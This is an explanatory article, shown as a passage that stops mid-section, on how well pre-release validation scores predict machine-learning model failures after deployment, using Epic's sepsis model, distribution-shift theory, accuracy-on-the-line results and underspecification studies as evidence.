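# Predicting deployment failures from in-distribution validation signals

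## What a validation score measures and what changes at deployment

Before releasing a machine-learning model, developers usually test it on examples they kept out of its training. The share it gets right is its validation score, which developers and buyers tend to treat as a forecast of how well the model will do in use. The forecast can be wrong because, after release, the model is used on patients, photographs or questions that differ from those in the test. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. Much of the research on it is about building models that handle new data better. A narrower line of research leaves the model unchanged and studies how well evidence from before release can predict how often it will fail afterwards.

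### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when doctors catch it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American vendor of electronic health records, released a model that reads a patient's record several times an hour and gives a risk score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's own documents put its AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. (AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it; guessing gives 0.5.)

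In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a check of Epic's sepsis prediction model on about 38,500 stays at their own hospital. They measured an AUROC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but still missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied that the analysis ignored the tuning a hospital should do before real use, and that the threshold was low, meant for teams that want to flag more patients. That is a fair point about the false alarms, but it does less to explain the 0.63, since AUROC covers every possible threshold.

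A better explanation is that the two sides defined sepsis differently. Epic identified it from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, whereas the Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use. "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," Singh said in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news release from the University of Michigan's health-policy institute (IHPI), adding that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic's figure may well have been accurate for sepsis as Epic defined it.

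Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, using a different kind of model that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model. Epic's internal tests of the new version had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time they roughly predicted performance at deployment, though results varied more across the real hospitals than across the test sites. The new model was already triggering alerts during the study, and doctors' reactions to those alerts may have made it look more accurate than it was. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations were using the new model and more than 100 were still using the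 original.

### What a held-out score guarantees

Training data are the examples the learning procedure uses to set the model's parameters. Validation data normally come from the same source, but the developer keeps them out of training. Deployment data are the data the model receives once people use it, and they usually come from a different source. Data from the same source as the training set are called in-distribution (ID), and data from a different source are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

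Practitioners usually create a validation set by collecting one pool of examples, shuffling it and setting part of it aside. Shuffling makes every held-out example a random draw from the same source as the training data, so the model's average score on those examples estimates its average score on all further draws from that source. This reasoning does not extend to data from other sources. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) write in *Accuracy on the Line* that a small test error certifies performance on new samples "from exactly the same distribution as the training set".

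A validation score has a sampling error, because another random draw of examples would have given a slightly different result. For a model with true accuracy *p* and a test of *n* independent examples, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If a model gets 900 of 1,000 held-out examples right, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 88.1% to 91.9%. With 10,000 examples, the margin shrinks to about 0.6 points either way. This calculation assumes that the developer did not use the same examples to choose the model. If the developer tests fifty candidates on the same examples and picks the best one, its score will be a little too high, because luck contributed to its ranking. Careful developers therefore keep a separate test set for the final measurement.

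Sampling error rarely causes deployment failures. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) retested Epic's first model on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan and got an AUROC of 0.62 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.63), 14 points below Epic's lowest figure. More validation data from Epic's original hospitals would have made the developer's estimate more precise but would not have reduced the gap.

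### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let *x* be the input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and *y* the correct label. A data source is a joint probability distribution *p*(*x*, *y*), which can be factored as *p*(*x*) times *p*(*y* | *x*) or as *p*(*y*) times *p*(*x* | *y*). The standard kinds of shift come from changing one factor in a product and holding the other fixed.

**Covariate shift** is a change in *p*(*x*) while *p*(*y* | *x*) stays the same. For example, suppose a pedestrian detector is trained on summer footage and then used in December. The December images are darker, but whether a given image shows a pedestrian doesn't depend on the month.

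**Label shift** is a change in *p*(*y*) while *p*(*x* | *y*) stays the same. For example, flu causes much the same symptoms in July and January, but far more of the people who come in coughing in January have it. Label shift can have a large effect on a fixed model. If an alarm catches 60% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, about 31% of its alerts are correct where 7% of patients have the disease, but only about 11% are correct where 2% have it. Wong and colleagues found a similar range in practice, with sepsis in 2.2% to 7.1% of encounters across the four health systems they studied.

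**Concept shift** is a change in *p*(*y* | *x*) while *p*(*x*) stays the same. Suppose a model learns to mark houses as expensive or cheap from their size and address. Ten years later the houses are the same, but many of the labels are out of date. Sepsis is an unusually clean example because medicine has several official definitions of it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently on 198,494 encounters in one Massachusetts health system. They scored the same predictions against three of those definitions, so only the meaning of the label changed. The definitions identified 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases of sepsis, and the corresponding AUROCs were 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94.

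In a pure covariate shift, *p*(*x*) changes while *p*(*y* | *x*) stays the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) illustrates covariate shift with the rise in human height over the past century, during which the ratio of men to women held steady. But this is not a pure covariate shift for a model that predicts sex from height. Both sexes have grown, so a person who is 170 cm tall is less likely to be a man now than in 1900, which means *p*(*y* | *x*) has changed too.

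The kind of shift to expect depends on the data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), covariate shift dominates in computer vision, where people label images consistently, while in tabular data the relationship between input and label often changes because the table omits a relevant variable. Real deployments mix these kinds of shift. Epic's first sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, and those differences affect both inputs and labels. A developer with only unlabelled deployment data cannot in general tell which kind of shift has occurred. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*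 that such data do not determine the model's accuracy without some assumption about the shift.

### Spurious features

Some shifts do more damage than others because of the features the model has learned to rely on. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data, but elsewhere it doesn't predict the label or predicts it in the opposite direction. If most cows in a photo collection stand on grass, a model can do well by looking for grass, but it will then miss a cow on a beach. Validation doesn't reveal this problem because the held-out photos come from the same collection, where looking for grass also works.

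Epic's first model had a feature of this sort. Its inputs included orders for antibiotics, which doctors place when they already suspect an infection. Such an order is an excellent sign of sepsis in a completed hospital record, but the alarm is meant for patients whom nobody suspects yet, and they have no such order. Kamran and colleagues measured how much this mattered by changing which predictions they counted. The AUROC was 0.87 when they included every prediction up to discharge and 0.62 when they included only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also left out everything after the first sign that doctors had begun to test or treat for sepsis. Part of the drop may come from thinner records early in a stay. Using antibiotic orders as an input is, strictly speaking, label leakage, meaning that information about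 the answer has slipped into the inputs, and some writers would distinguish it from spurious correlation. The consequence for forecasting performance is the same, because the score was high for a reason that did not hold when the model was used on patients.

### The classical distance bound

Theory offers one guarantee that does extend to new data. For a model *f*, with accuracy acc_D(*f*) on the original distribution D and acc_D′(*f*) on the new distribution D′,

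|acc_D(*f*) − acc_D′(*f*)| ≤ *d*(D, D′),

where *d* is a distance between the two distributions, for instance the total variation distance. That distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that D and D′ assign to any one set of cases. The proof takes a line. The cases that *f* gets right form a set, and the accuracy of *f* on each distribution is the probability of that set, so the two accuracies cannot differ by more than the largest gap there is.

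Usually *d* is large, which makes the bound weak. If cases from an old and a new hospital are mixed in equal parts, and an observer can tell from the file alone which hospital a case came from 95% of the time, then *d* must be at least 0.9, because the best possible observer is right with probability (1 + *d*)/2. For a model with 95% accuracy at the old hospital, the lower bound on accuracy at the new one is then at most 5%, which is consistent with the model being right almost always or almost never. Hospitals are easy to tell apart by details such as the layout of a form or the tint of a stained tissue slide, and total variation counts these differences even if they have no bearing on the diagnosis.

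Later theorists tried to count only the differences between old and new data that matter to the kind of model being used. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) collects results in which the error on new data is at most the sum of the error on the old data, a narrower measure of the distance between the two sets of inputs, and the combined error of the best single model for both. The last term depends on the labels of the new data, which the developer doesn't have.

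Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, identify a further problem with bounds that include a term for concept shift. This term compares the old labelling rule with the new one on the same inputs. If deployment brings inputs that the old source never produced, the old rule is undefined for them, and the term can take any value. Chen and Xia instead use entropic optimal transport to pair each old input with new inputs close to it, then compare labels across the pairs. The resulting bound can be estimated from samples, but these need labels from both the old source and deployment, so the method suits a hospital auditing a model it already runs better than a vendor about to ship one. The bound is also still a ceiling on the error, not a prediction of it.

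### Ranking, accuracy and the rate of a harm

People who ask whether a model will work after release may want to know which of two models will do better, how accurate one model will be, or how often it will cause a particular harm. Each question needs different evidence, and the answers can differ widely, as the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues show.

Ranking models is the least demanding task. If the new data are harder for both models, both scores fall, but their order can stay the same. Epic's second version beat the first at every site and at every threshold, so a hospital choosing between them could have relied on the results from any other site. The distance bound would not have shown which version was better, since a large *d* allows either order.

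Predicting accuracy requires knowing how far the score will fall, which varied by site. The same design, tuned locally each time, reached 0.82 in Michigan and 0.92 at a hospital in Cleveland. Such differences sometimes follow a pattern. Miller and colleagues found that for many image classifiers, accuracy on new data is close to a linear function of validation accuracy once both are suitably rescaled.

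How often a model causes a particular harm depends on factors that an overall score leaves out, such as the alert threshold and the site. False sepsis alerts, for example, take up nurses' time and teach staff to ignore later alerts. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Across sites, the thresholds ranged from 14 to 37, and between 74% and 87% of alerts were false. A hospital that used another hospital's threshold could have had quite different rates of both missed cases and false alerts.

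Unlike false alerts, many of the harms that worry developers of general-purpose AI systems are too rare to count in a validation set. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 uses, a validation set of 1,000 representative examples has about a 99% chance of containing no instance of it. At ten million uses a day, the model would do it about 100 times daily.

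## Accuracy on the line: predicting accuracy on new data from validation accuracy

If models lose accuracy on new data in a regular way, a developer can predict the loss from the validation score. Strong evidence of such a regularity came from research into a different problem, the reuse of test sets. By 2019, computer-vision researchers had spent almost ten years comparing their models on the same few public test sets, so the best scores might partly reflect a fit to those particular images.

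### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked for this kind of overfitting in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by collecting new test images for two of the most popular benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The team drew the new images from the same sources as the originals and followed the original labelling instructions. They then ran about a decade's worth of published models on the resulting 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

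Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the ranking hardly changed. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and slipped to third place, while AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed 64th. A straight line described the ImageNet results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%.

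For CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, meaning that each percentage point gained on the old test set came with a gain of about 1.69 points on the new one. A slope above 1 is evidence against overfitting, because later models had been tuned more on the old test sets, and overfitting should have made their gains smaller on new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

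They also built two more test sets from the same pool of ImageNet candidates, changing only how many human annotators had to agree that an image showed its labelled object. Compared with the original test set, the models' average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the closest replica, 3.2 points lower on another version, and 2.1 points higher on a version made of the images that annotators accepted most often. The models' accuracies followed a different line for each of the three sets.

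Much of the ImageNet drop came from a statistical error. Recht and colleagues had matched new images to old ones by the share of annotators who accepted the label, often with only about ten annotators per image. With so few, some ambiguous images score well by luck, and the new candidates included more ambiguous images than ImageNet, whose makers had already filtered it. The new set therefore ended up harder without the team noticing, which lowered every model's accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed each image to 40 annotators and measured an average acceptance rate of 80.7% for the new set and 85.2% for the original. They estimated that correcting for this bias leaves only 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

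### Fitting the line

Miller and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends beyond rebuilt test sets. For each pair of data sources they followed the same procedure:

1. Train many models on data from one source, varying the architecture, the amount of training data, the random seed and the optimisation method.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out data from that source (ID accuracy) and on data from the other source (OOD accuracy).
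3. Plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis.

They did this with more than 3,000 models, from modern neural networks to older methods such as random forests and nearest neighbours.

Before fitting a line they applied the probit transform to both accuracies. This is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, written Φ⁻¹. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.5% into about 1.96, and it stretches the scale towards both ends. Going from 50% to 60% is a step of 0.25 on the probit scale, while going from 89% to 99% is a step of 1.10. The fitted relation is

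Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + *b*,

where *a* is the slope and *b* the intercept, which some papers call the bias. The transform makes a visible difference. When Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, examined the rebuilt ImageNet test, the worst miss of a line fitted to plain accuracies was 4.4 points, and on the probit scale it was 1.0.

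Miller and colleagues reported the following fits. R² is the share of the variation in probit-scaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, so an R² of 1 means every model lies exactly on the line.

| ID data | OOD data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 (rebuilt test set) | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 (second rebuilt test set) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same classes, other image source) | 949 | 0.991 |
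| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 (nearly the same classes, other image source) | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 (rebuilt test set) | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects (rendered objects) | Other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| FMoW-WILDS (satellite images, 2002–2013) | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
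| iWildCam-WILDS (wildlife cameras), pretrained models | Cameras at new locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite result is especially relevant to deployment because models are often trained on old images and used on later ones. The iWildCam fits are much looser, and an R² of 0.536 is too low for a useful forecast. Some other shifts, including tumour detection in tissue slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17), showed no clear linear trend.

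R² can also make a fit look better than it is. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting OOD accuracy, includes a case where a few outliers with accuracies below 40% produced a high R² even though the method ranked the models poorly. A developer should therefore look at the plot and the size of the prediction errors in percentage points.

Some changes to training move a model along the line rather than off it. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, Miller and colleagues varied model size and regularisation, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the images. The line fitted with an R² of 0.99 each time. More data of the same kind therefore improved OOD accuracy by about as much as the line predicted from the gain in validation accuracy. Fitting the line also takes less compute, because half-trained and small models can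 be used as data points.

### A worked example: ImageNet-V2

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted 50 ImageNet models and obtained a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309, with an R² of 0.997. Take a model with 80% validation accuracy. Its probit value is 0.842. Multiplying by 0.946 and subtracting 0.309 gives 0.487, and Φ(0.487) is about 0.69, so the model should be wrong on about 31% of the new images. The same steps for better models give:

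| Validation error | Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) | Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) | Predicted OOD error | OOD error ÷ validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.842 | 0.487 | 31% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 1.282 | 0.903 | 18% | 1.8 |
| 5% | 1.645 | 1.247 | 11% | 2.1 |

As models improve, the gap between validation accuracy and accuracy on new data narrows from 11 to 6 percentage points, but the ratio of error on new data to validation error grows. For example, if an older model made 1.6 times as many errors in use as in validation, a developer who applies that factor to a new model with 5% validation error will expect 8% error in use, while the line predicts 11%.

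The lower rows of the table are less reliable. The ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested had accuracies between 21% and 83%. In that range, a line on plain accuracies fits nearly as well as one on the probit scale, so the results can't show which formula is right for more accurate models. For a model with 20% validation error, their plain formula and the probit line both predict 31% error on new data. For a model with 5% validation error, the plain formula predicts 15% and the probit line 11%. For a model with no validation error, the plain formula predicts 9% and the probit line predicts none.

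The relation can also be nonlinear. ImageNet-A is a test set containing only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 network had misclassified. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found that models weaker than this network scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. For stronger models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. A line fitted to the weaker models would have badly underestimated the stronger models' accuracy on ImageNet-A.

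### Effective robustness

Once there is a line, it can serve as a baseline. Taori and colleagues define the effective robustness of a model *f* as

ρ(*f*) = acc_OOD(*f*) − β(acc_ID(*f*)),

where β is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a given ID accuracy. They give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new data, but much of that comes from its being more accurate in general. If the shift were the one from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, the fit in the worked example would put the first model about 6 points above the line and the second about 6 points below. For a developer who uses the line to predict accuracy, effective robustness is simply the error of the prediction.

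Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used a technique meant to make them more robust. On photographs from new sources, these techniques brought little or no effective robustness. Training on much more data sometimes helped. On ImageNet-V2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, and one trained on a billion Instagram pictures was 1.5 points above, but another, trained on 300 million images, was 0.23 points below. The line therefore predicted the ImageNet-V2 accuracy of nearly all models to within a couple of points, including many that were meant to be more robust.

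A model can have high effective robustness and still be inaccurate. Suppose a developer takes the 80% model from the worked example and replaces half its answers with random guesses. Its accuracy falls to about 40% on ImageNet and 34% on ImageNet-V2. The line predicts only 29% on ImageNet-V2 for a 40% model, so the change has added five points of effective robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy that a technique causes. For example, on a test that scores each model on its worst answer among neighbouring video frames, networks trained to resist small malicious changes to images averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness.

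### Pretraining and the choice of line

Developers now often start with a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large, general dataset, and fine-tune it by training it further on data for their own task. A pretrained model has seen data from outside the ID source, so it may not follow the same line as models trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues found that whether it does depends on the task. Models pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images were more accurate than models trained from scratch but stayed on the same line. On iWildCam, the pretrained models followed a different line, and the position of that line also depended on weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's parameters small.

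Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet shows animals and objects from many angles, which helps with photos from wildlife cameras at new sites, whereas satellite images are always taken from straight above. They did not test this.

How a pretrained model is used also matters. ImageNet models applied to CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning formed yet another line, closer to equal accuracy on both test sets. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, was slightly above the usual line when used without fine-tuning. A developer who fits the line to models trained from scratch and then releases a fine-tuned one may therefore predict its accuracy from the wrong line. It is safer to fit the line to models that share the pretraining and fine-tuning recipe of the one to be released.

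### Why the points fall on a line

The classical distance bound allows OOD accuracy to vary widely at a given validation accuracy, so it doesn't explain why the points fall so close to a line. Recht and colleagues sketched a simple mechanism. Each image has a difficulty τ, normally distributed with mean *m* and variance *v*, and each model has a skill *s*. The model classifies an image correctly with probability Φ(*s* − τ), so its accuracy averaged over all images is Φ((*s* − *m*)/√(*v* + 1)). The probit transform removes the outer Φ, leaving an expression linear in *s*. This holds for both test sets, so the two transformed accuracies are linear functions of each other. A negative intercept, as for ImageNet-V2, means that the new images are harder on average. The sketch assumes that all models find the same images hard, and Recht and colleagues did not present it as the true explanation.

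Miller and colleagues make assumptions about the data instead. In their Gaussian model, two labels, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, are equally common. Inputs with label *y* form a round, normally distributed cloud in *d* dimensions with centre *y***μ** and spread σ. The shift multiplies **μ** by α, adds a step of length β in a random direction **Δ**, and multiplies the spread by γ. A linear classifier with weights **θ** predicts the label from the sign of **θ**·**x**. Its accuracy on the original data is Φ(**θ**·**μ**/(σ‖**θ**‖)), and working out the same expression for the new data gives

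Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) × cos(**θ**, **Δ**).

The last factor is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. With 100,000 dimensions, the cosine is smaller than about 0.009 with 95% probability. The second term is therefore close to zero, and all linear classifiers lie close to one line with slope α/γ.

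This argument holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier. It fails if an adversary who knows the classifier chooses the shift, or if pretraining data contain information about the shift, which would fit the iWildCam result. The cloud must also keep its shape. Miller and colleagues tested this condition by adding two kinds of random noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images (the same pattern of variation across pixels), and 0.44 when it was equally strong in every direction. The theoretical model is still very different from real image classification. It has only two classes, the proof covers only linear classifiers, and the resulting line has no intercept, whereas the fit for ImageNet-V2 has a sizeable one.

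Mania and Sra look at which images the models get right, without making assumptions about the shape of the data. For example, three models might have validation accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, with each better model getting right every image that the weaker ones do. The 70% model then gets one block of images right that the 60% model gets wrong, and the 80% model adds a second block. Images like those in each block may make up a larger or smaller share of the new data. If both shares change by about the same factor, the gaps between the three accuracies keep their proportions and the points stay on a line.

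Real models come fairly close to this ideal. Mania and Sra compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and measured how often the weaker model was right where the better one was wrong. This happened on less than 9% of images for every pair, and on less than 5% for about three quarters of the pairs. If a model with 60% accuracy and one with 80% accuracy made errors independently, it would happen on 12% of images. The shift to ImageNet-V2 was also mild in the required sense. The probability of each relevant block fell by at most 31% or rose by at most 38%, and the largest change in each direction was within a percentage point of these limits. This condition is much weaker than a small total variation distance, because it concerns only images on which some models succeed and others fail.

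For three models at 60%, 70% and 80% whose errors overlap to the typical degree, these conditions guarantee a line that passes within 4.2 points of each. The actual probit fit was within one point for all the models, so the conditions explain a rough line but not one this precise. Mania and Sra suspect that the excellent probit fit may be partly luck, since two joined straight segments fitted the ImageNet results almost equally well. They also leave open why models resemble each other so much. If the reason is similar training data, a model trained on very different data could fall off the line, and they guess that this is why CLIP did better on ImageNet-V2 than the line predicted.

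### Newer tests

*Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest recent challenge to accuracy on the line. It evaluated 3,000 designs of the vision transformer, a common type of image network, that differed in depth, width and similar properties. Each design was tested on ImageNet and eight shifted versions of it. The designs' ranking by ImageNet accuracy only weakly predicted their ranking on most of the shifted test sets. The correlation was strongest for the mildest shift, and designs that were the best of their size on ImageNet were generally not the best on the shifted test sets.

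These designs had an average range of only 1.39 points in validation accuracy, but their OOD accuracies had an average range of 3.80 points, and 11.85 in the most extreme case. The models of Recht and colleagues covered 62 points of ImageNet accuracy, so a scatter of two or three points barely affects the linear trend. Among models that differ by one point, the same scatter can reverse the ranking. The 3,000 designs also took their weights from three large shared networks instead of being trained separately, and two of the test sets, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-D, contain images selected because models had failed on them. The study therefore limits the usefulness of the line without refuting it. A model with much higher validation accuracy will probably do better after release, but validation accuracy is a poor guide for choosing between finalists a point apart, a choice developers often face.

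Work on language models supports the same conclusion for large differences. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) takes it as known that language models with better in-domain scores tend to do better on other data. The study tests whether performance on one OOD test set correlates with performance on another. It first removes the part of both scores that in-domain performance explains, since that part alone would make them correlate.

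Measures other than average accuracy may not have a linear relationship between validation and new data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines provenance shift, which can arise when a dataset combines several sources and the link between source and label later changes. Across five training runs with different random seeds, worst-group accuracy in validation did not correlate strongly with worst-group accuracy after the shift. The size of the shift was a much better predictor of worst-group accuracy after the shift. Five runs is a small sample. Also, developers usually know the validation score but not how large the shift will be.

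### The need for labelled OOD data

To fit the line, a developer needs correct labels for the new data to measure the OOD accuracy of several models. Baek and colleagues point out that even checking whether a line exists requires these labels. This limits the method before a first release, because a developer who has labelled deployment data can test the model on them directly. The line is more useful afterwards, when new models need evaluating. For example, a hospital that has labelled one batch of its scans and tested a range of models on it can estimate the accuracy of later models of the same kind from their validation scores alone, as long as its scans stay similar.

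The slope and intercept vary too much, even between similar shifts, to reuse a line fitted on one for another. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are both attempts to rebuild the same test set from the same image collection, with different annotators. Under the fits that Baek and colleagues report, a model with 5% validation error should have about 12% error on CIFAR-10.1 and about 16% on CIFAR-10.2.

The labelled sample also has to be large enough. With 2,000 images, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 85% of the time has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. Adding more models to the plot doesn't remove this uncertainty, because all of them are tested on the same images, and an unusually easy sample raises the whole line. For neural networks, Baek and colleagues estimated the line's slope and intercept without labels, from how often pairs of models give the same answer.

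## When the relation is weak or reversed

For some shifts, models with the same validation accuracy differ so much on new data that no line fits the relation between ID and OOD accuracy. The best-known case is Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue from breast cancer patients at several hospitals. A model must decide whether each image contains tumour tissue. The OOD images come from a hospital that supplied no training data and that stains and scans its slides differently. Miller and colleagues tested a range of models on Camelyon17 and found that those with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95%.

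Averaging each model over ten training runs left the spread wide, and pretraining on ImageNet did not tighten the relation. Strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) reduced the spread a good deal but did not remove it.

Part of the cause may be that images from the same slide look alike, so thousands of test images provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones. Miller and colleagues simulated this by filling a CIFAR-10 dataset with altered copies of a few images. OOD accuracy became much more variable when they did this to the test set than to the training set. The usual standard error of a test score assumes independent examples, so it would understate this uncertainty.

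### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Validation cannot distinguish these models, so arbitrary details of the training run determine which one the developer gets.

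With underspecification, two models trained by the same procedure can fail in different ways after release, and one of them may not fail at all. This differs from the usual account of spurious features, in which every well-trained model should learn a spurious feature that improves validation accuracy, so all of them should fail in the same way.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of epidemics that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days *D* for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*, so the case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. If the growth rate is 0.2 per day, β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.7 with *D* = 2 fit the early data equally well. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and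 under 5% with the second. In their simulations, the forecast depended on the value of *D* at which fitting started.

Neural networks have millions of parameters, so training can produce many different networks that perform equally well in validation but differently on shifted data. D'Amour and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 image network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. Validation accuracy was almost identical across runs, at 75.9% give or take 0.11 points, but performance on shifted images varied substantially.

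In one study of genetic risk scores, validation results revealed little about how well models worked on a different population. Many genetic variants occur together so often that a model can use one in place of another. The researchers used data from mostly British participants to build 1,000 linear models of eye pressure, each with a different selection of these interchangeable variants. All the models did about equally well on held-out British participants, but their results varied far more on participants with other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.135, so a model's rank on British participants accounted for only about 2% of the variation in its rank on the others.

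A developer can look for underspecification by training several models that differ only in their random seed and running them all on a stress test, a test designed to probe one weakness. If the results vary widely and do not follow the validation scores, a single model's validation score is a poor forecast. The check requires several complete training runs, which can be expensive for large models.

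### Four patterns in 172 pairs of datasets

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) ran the largest survey of how often the linear relation between ID and OOD accuracy holds, in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They took nine types of image network pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned them on one dataset at a time and tested them on others with the same labels. The study covers 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets and more than 31,000 fine-tuned networks. Plots of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy typically showed one of four patterns.

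| Pattern | Example (ID → OOD) | What validation accuracy reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Clip art → sketches | Models with higher scores do better on the new data |
| Vertical line | Sketches → photographs | Almost nothing, because models with nearly equal scores do very differently |
| Horizontal line | Infographics → quick drawings | Nothing, because every model does badly |
| No clear trend | One wildlife camera → another | Almost nothing, although the scores vary |

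A validation score alone is not enough to tell which row applies, but agreement between pairs of models can serve as a warning sign when there are no OOD labels. Even when the line rises for a whole test set, better models can do worse on some groups of images within it.

The vertical line may appear because the ID task is too easy, so that good and mediocre networks all score close to 100%. Wenzel and colleagues point out that the same networks should then rank highest on every OOD dataset, but the order seemed largely random from one pair of datasets to the next.

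The relation looks much stronger when errors are averaged over all the tasks. The network type with the lowest ID error (10.1%) also had the lowest OOD error (36.4%), and the type with the highest ID error (14.5%) had the highest OOD error (44.3%). Validation accuracy is therefore a sensible default for choosing a model when nothing is known about the shift, even though it can be useless for a particular shift.

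Among measures that need only ID data, validation accuracy best predicted OOD accuracy, and adding tests on artificially corrupted images barely improved the prediction. Accuracy on other real OOD datasets was a better predictor than validation accuracy. For a company that sells tumour detectors, this suggests that testing on scans from one more hospital would predict OOD accuracy better than testing on blurred copies of its existing scans.

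### Inverse correlations

Wenzel and colleagues never observed a case where higher validation accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy, and they advised developers to concentrate on validation accuracy. In 2023, Teney, Lin and colleagues reported several such cases, beginning with Camelyon17, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*.

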